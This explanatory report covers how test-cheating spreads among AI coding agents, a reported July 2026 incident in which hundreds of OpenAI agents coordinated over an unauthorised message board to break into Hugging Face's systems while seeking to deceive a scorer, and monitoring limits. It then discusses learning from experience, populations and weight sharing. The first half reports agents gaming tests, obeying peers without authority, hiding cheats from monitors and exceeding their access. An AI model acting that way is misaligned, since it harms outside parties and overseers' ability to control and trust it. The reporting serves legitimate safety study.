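An agent that sees a peer's cheat accepted learns both that cheating is tolerated and how to do it. Vaid separated the two and found that apparent permission was enough to start the cheating, even with no cheat to copy. Among agents that worked alone and had read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose shared record was still empty.

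Agents also copied cheats that had earned no approval, so the method matters too. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

The influence seems to stay mostly in an agent's context. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. Starting a new session may therefore remove much of the influence, though it could not remove a trait in the weights.

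### How far cheating spreads

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. None of the work was labelled as accepted. One planted agent always cheated, and another 64 were planted to be always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule, so one cheating agent doesn't always lead others to cheat.

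Hu and colleagues studied what determines whether cheating spreads. Suppose each agent reads five passing submissions, copies a cheat 10% of the time if one of the five contains it, and otherwise solves 40% of problems honestly. If a small share x of passing submissions contain a cheat, the share of agents who see one is about 5x, and the share who copy it is about 0.5x. The share of cheating in the next round's passing submissions is then about 0.5x / 0.4 = 1.25x, so cheating grows. If agents solved 80% of problems honestly, the share would shrink to about 0.63x.

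Their experiments fit this pattern. When the tasks were of mixed difficulty, honest solutions generally reduced the share of cheating ones. On hard tasks, cheating sometimes persisted after the agent that started it had gone. In one series with Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating increased as the justifications accompanying the copied code became more persuasive.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in ordinary use. But cheating can also start without a researcher planting it. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library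 to all the remaining problems. Other agents examined the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints.

### Warnings and reviews

Warnings reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments, but their timing and placement mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% cheated if the record showed acceptance. In teams with one cheater and no acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note above an honest agent's code had almost no effect. In the networks, warnings held cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

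Hu and colleagues found that reviewing the code before delivery also reduced cheating, whether the coder or a separate agent did the review. Separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions too. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record helps. The experiments tested neither idea.

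### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI went beyond copying one another and organised an attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this happened during tests of the models' hacking abilities. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

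OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. Each had to break into a piece of test software in a specified way, but many of the tasks were impossible. On July 8, an agent that was stuck asked for help in a shared service that other agents could read. More than 50 agents joined the resulting message board within a few hours. By July 13, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

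The agents shared findings, tools and ways of getting around restrictions. They could soon produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They therefore spent much of their joint work looking for ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

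Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI did not state the number of attacking agents in its report, but it confirmed the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

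Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may contain errors or be too charitable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### From example to joint plan

The agents were partly following each other's example in the incident. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, often soon after finding it. But the agents also made plans. One coordinator gave out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of theirs. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved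 some of the results alone.

Agents also took instructions from peers that had no authority to give them. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this could do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

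OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. It believes the communication grew out of training in teamwork. Reinforcement learning can explain both behaviours without any hidden trait passing from another model. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that are safe alone may not form a safe group, and that copies of one model may all go wrong together.

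### Stopping joint plans

Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. OpenAI's security team cleared their message board in early July when it rebuilt the shared service, but the agents had a new one by July 8.

OpenAI has better evidence for the protections that it already used in its public products but not in these tests. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software reduced the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran its current monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning, on records of the incident, and estimates that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

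Monitoring also depends on agents writing down what they intend. When writing out their reasoning, two of the models that Hu and colleagues trained to cheat hid or disguised about 30% of their cheats, and two others hid or disguised nearly all of them. OpenAI has begun training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from peers and to stop safely when a task is impossible, but its August report gave no results for either.

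## Will future AI systems learn mainly from experience or from one another?

Today's leading models learn from human text, reinforcement learning and other models' outputs. Researchers disagree about which source will matter most once models have absorbed most of what people have written. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect the largest gains to come from agents' own experience. Researchers who study cultural evolution think those gains will come from populations of agents that build on one another's discoveries. Geoffrey Hinton stresses that identical digital models can share weights to pool what each has learned.

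### The case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can make a model competent but probably can't take it far beyond what people know. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's physics. Such a model would have to test its ideas against the world to find the mistakes it had inherited.

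They also think that rewards should come from the consequences of an action, not from an expert's opinion of it beforehand. If an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, an agent can't learn that an odd-looking recipe tastes better than the expert expects, but it can if people eat the cake and report how it tasted.

Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a program that learned to prove mathematical statements. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof still needed human proofs to get started, but Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to do without pre-training, according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. If that works, it will be much stronger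 evidence for the position.

The main obstacle to learning from experience is finding a reward. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports that most language-model agents still learn from expert examples, partly because many environments, such as websites, offer no reward that a program can check. *Echo* (2026) describes the same problem for agents already at work, which gather a great deal of experience but have no automatic way to know whether a change they made was what the user wanted.

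Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of measurable signals, such as heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. They propose that a separate network combine the signals relevant to a user's goal and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This method is untested, and agents can cheat when a signal doesn't match the goal, as the coding agents did with faulty tests.

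Agents can also learn from experience without changing their weights. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), 13 agents spent 30 hours on a simulated island and kept notes. The researchers then compared them with 13 otherwise identical agents whose memory files were empty. In a test, 62% of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with 15% of the others. The notes must have made the difference. Another agent could in principle read them too, and so learn socially from the first agent's experience.

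### The case for populations

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a lone learner tends to run out of new things to learn from. In a small, unchanging world, a reinforcement learner finds actions that earn rewards and repeats them, so it keeps seeing the same situations. In a large world, a useful behaviour may be so complicated that the agent never produces it by accident and so is never rewarded for it.

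Other agents can help with both problems because they keep changing the world. An agent new to chess that played only against a grandmaster would lose every game and never earn a reward. If it played against a copy of itself, it would win some games from the start, and its opponent would improve along with it.

Silver and Sutton count the same method as learning from experience. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which discovered new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself. The two groups also agree that imitation is not enough. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that ordinary imitation can only pass on behaviours already in the data. They add that when innovation takes a lot of effort, imitators may displace innovators, as in Rogers's model.

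The two groups disagree about where new problems will come from. Silver and Sutton expect that a rich enough world will supply them. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think agents need to compete, cooperate and specialise, so that each innovation creates an opening for the next. They call this compounding innovation and acknowledge that multi-agent methods had not yet achieved it.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Edward Hughes, suggest in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* that agents able to imitate an expert, like those in GoalCycle3D, could make cultural evolution a method for building more general AI. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), writing about people in *What makes us smart*, argue that scientific, legal and political institutions help crowds make good decisions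 by encouraging some ways of thinking and suppressing others.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply this idea to AI and expect the next large increase in intelligence to come from societies of people and agents, with defined roles like those of judge and jury. An agent with a difficult task could copy itself, give each copy a different part and combine the results. As evidence, they cite their finding that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between several points of view, which helps explain the models' accuracy. That finding concerns debate inside a single model, so it doesn't show that several separate agents would do better.

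Some direct evidence comes from populations of language-model agents. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that cumulative culture can arise among them when survival pressure, limits on what each agent can handle and lasting shared artifacts reinforce one another. However, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might progress beyond human level, notes that specialisation in today's groups is often superficial. The members may all be the same general model with different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel. DeepSeek and Nvidia come closer to combining different kinds of expertise by using several specialist models to teach one general model.

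### How identical copies share weights

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes a way of learning from others that is unavailable to animals. Thousands of copies of one model can each study different data, work out how their weights should change and then all adopt the average change. If Δ₁ is the first copy's proposed change, Δ₂ the second's and so on up to N copies, then

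new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N.

Suppose two copies of a small mushroom-foraging network both have the weights 0.5 and 0.5. The first copy would change its weights by +0.2 and 0, based on the mushrooms it has seen. The second has seen different mushrooms and would change its weights by 0 and −0.4. If both copies instead apply the average change, +0.1 and −0.2, they end up with 0.6 and 0.3, and each has learned something from mushrooms that only the other saw.

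If each copy's proposed change is one ordinary training step on the same number of examples, the result is exactly what a single network would get from one step on all the examples together. The copies therefore work as one learner that can process many examples at once.

People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same connections. They have to teach by words and demonstrations, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Low-power analog computers that learned to exploit the quirks of their own hardware would have the same limitation. What such a computer had learned would be lost when its hardware failed, unless a newer one had learned to mimic its outputs. Digital computers use more energy, but their weights can be used on any suitable machine.

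In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share. A 300-character note, like those Liu's agents left for their successors, is about 2,400 bits, roughly 400 million times smaller. These figures measure message size, not how much the receiver learns.

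### The limits of weight sharing

Averaging works only if each weight does the same job in every copy. Take a network with two inner units, one that responds to dark stalks and one that responds to spots. A second network might have the same two units in the opposite order. The two networks could behave identically, but these are their weights and the average:

| | Unit 1: stalks, spots | Unit 2: stalks, spots |
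|---|---|---|
| First network | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Second network | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

After averaging, both units respond equally to stalks and spots, so the network can no longer tell them apart. Models from different companies usually also differ in size and design, so they can't be averaged directly.

Even identical copies of a network can diverge if they train separately for many steps before their weights are averaged. Each copy computes its later updates from weights the others don't have, so the average is no longer what one network would have learned from all the data, and it may perform worse than any of the copies.

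Different models can still share recordings of what they have done, but *From AGI to ASI* cautions that watching another agent may not provide enough information to learn how to make decisions. Suppose a model trains on recordings of an expert opening many doors, each with a different six-digit code, but the recordings don't show how the expert found the codes. The model may learn to type six digits without first finding the code, which won't help it open a new door.

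Developers currently use weight sharing mainly during training, when many chips hold the same model and process different parts of the data. Most models' weights stay fixed while people use them, so a million copies answering questions don't pool what they learn unless they write it down or the developer uses their records to train another model. Hinton's claim that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person therefore applies to training, not to what they learn while people use them.

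Sharing weights also doesn't produce discoveries by itself, because each copy still has to learn from experience, human text or a teacher. Hinton's position is therefore compatible with either of the others.

### What current models do

Development has moved some way towards Silver and Sutton's position. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the training stages that follow pre-training on human data have begun to use as much computing power as pre-training, or more. These later stages often include both reinforcement learning on artificial tasks and training on carefully selected data, some of which other models may have written, so the shift is only partly towards experience.

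Experience and teaching can also be two steps in one process. AlphaZero searches through possible moves to play better than its network could alone. The network then trains on the results, so the next search starts from a better network. *From AGI to ASI* treats this as a form of cultural evolution, since each version learns from what the previous one produced. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1 first learned largely by reinforcement learning and then taught smaller models.

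AI systems now have new knowledge to pass on. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard the logic problem 3-SAT is to solve. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of another refutation without human input. These results can't be copies of existing proofs, although the models had learned a great deal of human mathematics first.

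The record in other research is weaker. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 2%. In November, Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models reused existing ideas in research tasks and relied on their first attempts.

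One likely reason for the difference is that a computer can check a proof step by step, while testing each new training method requires an expensive experiment. Some of the proofs also came from internal models that may be stronger than the ones Epoch AI tested.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) also found signs that agents explore less widely than people, in this case in games with unfamiliar rules. In consecutive attempts at an unchanged game, the sequences of actions had an average similarity of 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for people. Wider exploration didn't always lead to higher scores, however. The best human player scored higher than a leading agent in two games and lower in two others, and in one of the games where the agent scored higher, some people had stopped testing their ideas.

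### From machines to people

In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) traces the move to AlphaGo's practice against itself, not to imitation of people. Human Go players have since improved, and there is evidence that they learned from such programs.

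*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that intelligent machines are changing all three processes by which culture evolves. Machines create new variants, such as game strategies and scientific results. Chatbots transmit ideas, and recommendation systems influence which ideas people see and therefore which ones spread.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,155 participants that tested whether people would keep a machine's discovery after the machine was gone. Each player made ten moves through a network of linked points, and each link added to or subtracted from the player's score. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn up to 2,000 points. A player who accepted three early losses of 50 could then collect 400 seven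 times, for a total of 2,650.

People tend to avoid losses, so few were likely to find the better strategy. A small reinforcement-learning program found it in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks, while people practised on six in the same time.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. The experiment then went like this:

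1. Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without being told whether it was a person or a machine.
2. The player watched that demonstrator solve a network, repeated the moves and then solved the same network alone. This happened with four networks.
3. The player solved four new networks, and the recordings became demonstrations for the next generation.

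In 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, people used the better strategy in every later generation. In the other 6, people learned it at first but later generations lost it. Among the 600 people in the 15 populations without machines, one person discovered the strategy and four others learned it from there. Nobody in the other 14 populations found it.

The players could apply the strategy to new networks, so they had learned more than a list of moves. In the populations that began with machines, about 30% to 50% of people in each later generation described the strategy in writing, although they knew the next generation wouldn't see their descriptions. But the average advantage over the human-only populations fell from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last.

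Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last:

- People seldom find it by themselves.
- People can learn it and pass it on.
- People can see that it works better.

Pilot experiments support the first two conditions. People found simple strategies without help, and couldn't learn ones that required long, precise sequences of moves. In computer simulations, strategies also died out when they were hard to pass on, or when learners couldn't reliably identify who was doing well. The main experiment satisfied all three conditions, so it doesn't show how much each one matters. It also displayed teachers' scores, which made good teachers unusually easy to find, and 87% of learners chose the best one available.

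The abilities of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have not spread in this way. Scientists use its predictions, but Brinkmann and colleagues note that it has not given them a new intuition for how proteins fold. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis seems easier to pass on, since researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

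If developers train future models on text that includes those simpler proofs, the models will in turn learn a machine's discovery in a form that people have improved. This is a reasonable inference, but none of these studies followed a discovery from machines to people and back. Brinkmann and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that models trained on one another's outputs will pass on strategies people can't understand, and human and machine cultures will grow apart.

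### If machines learned more from one another

Who pays for exploration will probably change first. Thinking Machines' experiments have measured how much cheaper copying can be than reinforcement learning. Companies might explore less if rivals could copy their results so cheaply. This is an inference, but leading developers already object to unauthorised distillation. As in Rogers's model, exploration probably wouldn't stop altogether. The problem should be smaller within one company, which can pay for a search once and use the result in all its models.

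Models might also become more alike. Averaging the weights of several copies makes them identical, and in experiments, agents that share discoveries can converge on a few approaches. Ferrarotti and colleagues warn that similar agents may fail in similar ways and spread one another's errors. Convergence across the whole industry is less certain, because companies use different designs, data and rewards. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open how much a group of nearly identical models can gain from working together.

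It would probably become harder to find out where a behaviour came from. Brinkmann and colleagues could trace every player in the last generation of the mixed populations back to a machine, because each learner had copied one recorded demonstrator. A model trained on text from thousands of sources has no single line of descent to trace. Averaging weights also obscures the source of a change. In the mushroom example, the first weight rose by 0.1 because the proposed changes from the two copies were +0.2 and 0, but it would have risen by the same amount if both had been +0.1.

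Subliminal learning makes errors even harder to trace to their source. Researchers have measured subliminal learning, but how difficult tracing would be among many companies' models is still an inference. Ferrarotti and colleagues expect this difficulty to complicate legal responsibility, since an error could come from one agent or from the way several agents influenced one another. Developers can make tracing easier by recording which model produced each piece of training data, but they can't do this for unlabelled text collected from the internet.
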